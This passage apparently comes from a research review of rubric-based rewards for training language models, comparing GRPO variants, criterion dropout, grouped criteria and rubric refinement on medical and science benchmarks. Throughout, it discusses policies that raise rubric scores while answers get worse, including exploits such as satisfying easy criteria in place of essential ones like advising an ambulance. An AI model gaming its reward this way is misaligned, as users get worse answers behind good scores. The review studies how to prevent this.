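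The result is still weak evidence, because it comes from one run and 1.2 points is well within the variation between repeated runs. The version tested also recalculated the weights from each group of responses instead of smoothing them over time, and it could not balance weight between categories of criteria because RubricHub has no category labels. But Tyagi is an author of both papers, so a careless implementation is unlikely.

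Two other groups have tested POW3R. Yazdani and colleagues found that it scored about 0.9 points above ordinary GRPO on rubrics like those used in training. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on four outside benchmarks of writing and general requests, where it averaged 53.0 and ordinary GRPO averaged 54.8. The results suggest that POW3R helps a policy satisfy its training rubric but does not necessarily help it write better answers.

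### Requiring related criteria to hold together

Another scoring change stops a response from making up for a missed essential criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorted the criteria in each medical rubric into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met all of its criteria. Suppose a group contains "tells the reader to call an ambulance", with weight 5, and two minor pieces of advice with weight 1 each. A response with only the minor advice scores 2/7 under the usual sum and 0 under grouping.

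With the wording of the criteria unchanged, grouping raised the trained policy's score on the doctors' separate criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Asking the judge for one overall score after it had read the whole rubric raised the policy's score to 36.7, while changing only the weights gave 25.3. The untrained model scored 54.1, so how the marks are combined accounts for only part of the damage in medicine.

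Wording mattered more in science. The policy lost 11.2 points there when trained with the usual sum, and rescoring the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of them. The full method, ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition under which the group fails, recovered 7.5.

Strict grouping also makes saturation more likely. When the researchers put all of a prompt's criteria into one group, in about two-thirds of GRPO's response groups every response received the same reward.

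### Rescoring and refinement together

Dropout is easier to adopt than refinement because it changes only one line of the reward function and does not require extra responses or a model to write criteria. But it only selects criteria from the original rubric, so it cannot add a missing criterion or correct a false one.

The rubric for nursemaid's elbow shows the limits of dropout. The user asked only for an age range, and some criteria sensibly require a brief answer. Others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and two synonymous terms used twice each. Dropout omits these criteria at some steps, but it is just as likely to omit the ones for brevity, whereas a reviser could delete only the bad ones.

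No study here has compared dropout alone, refinement alone and the two together. Yang, Guo and colleagues used RubricHub for all their runs, and its makers had already refined its rubrics before training. Their results therefore suggest that dropout can help even when rubrics have been refined, but they had no runs with unrefined rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the repairs it makes before training as "complementary" to methods such as dropout, but does not test the combination.

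*MetaRubric* comes closest to testing both changes together, since it rewrites criteria and reweights them. On the hard part of HealthBench, freezing only the wording hurt performance more than freezing only the weights, but the reverse was true on a dental X-ray test. This suggests that rewriting and rescoring can each help, though MetaRubric's reweighting is quite different from random dropout.

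Combining dropout with refinement during training would also require care, because a method that splits broad criteria into narrower ones may create near-duplicates, which random dropout handles badly. At a dropout rate of 50 per cent, a criterion written to stop an observed exploit would be missing about half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest setting the rate to zero for criteria that must always count, but they have not tried it.
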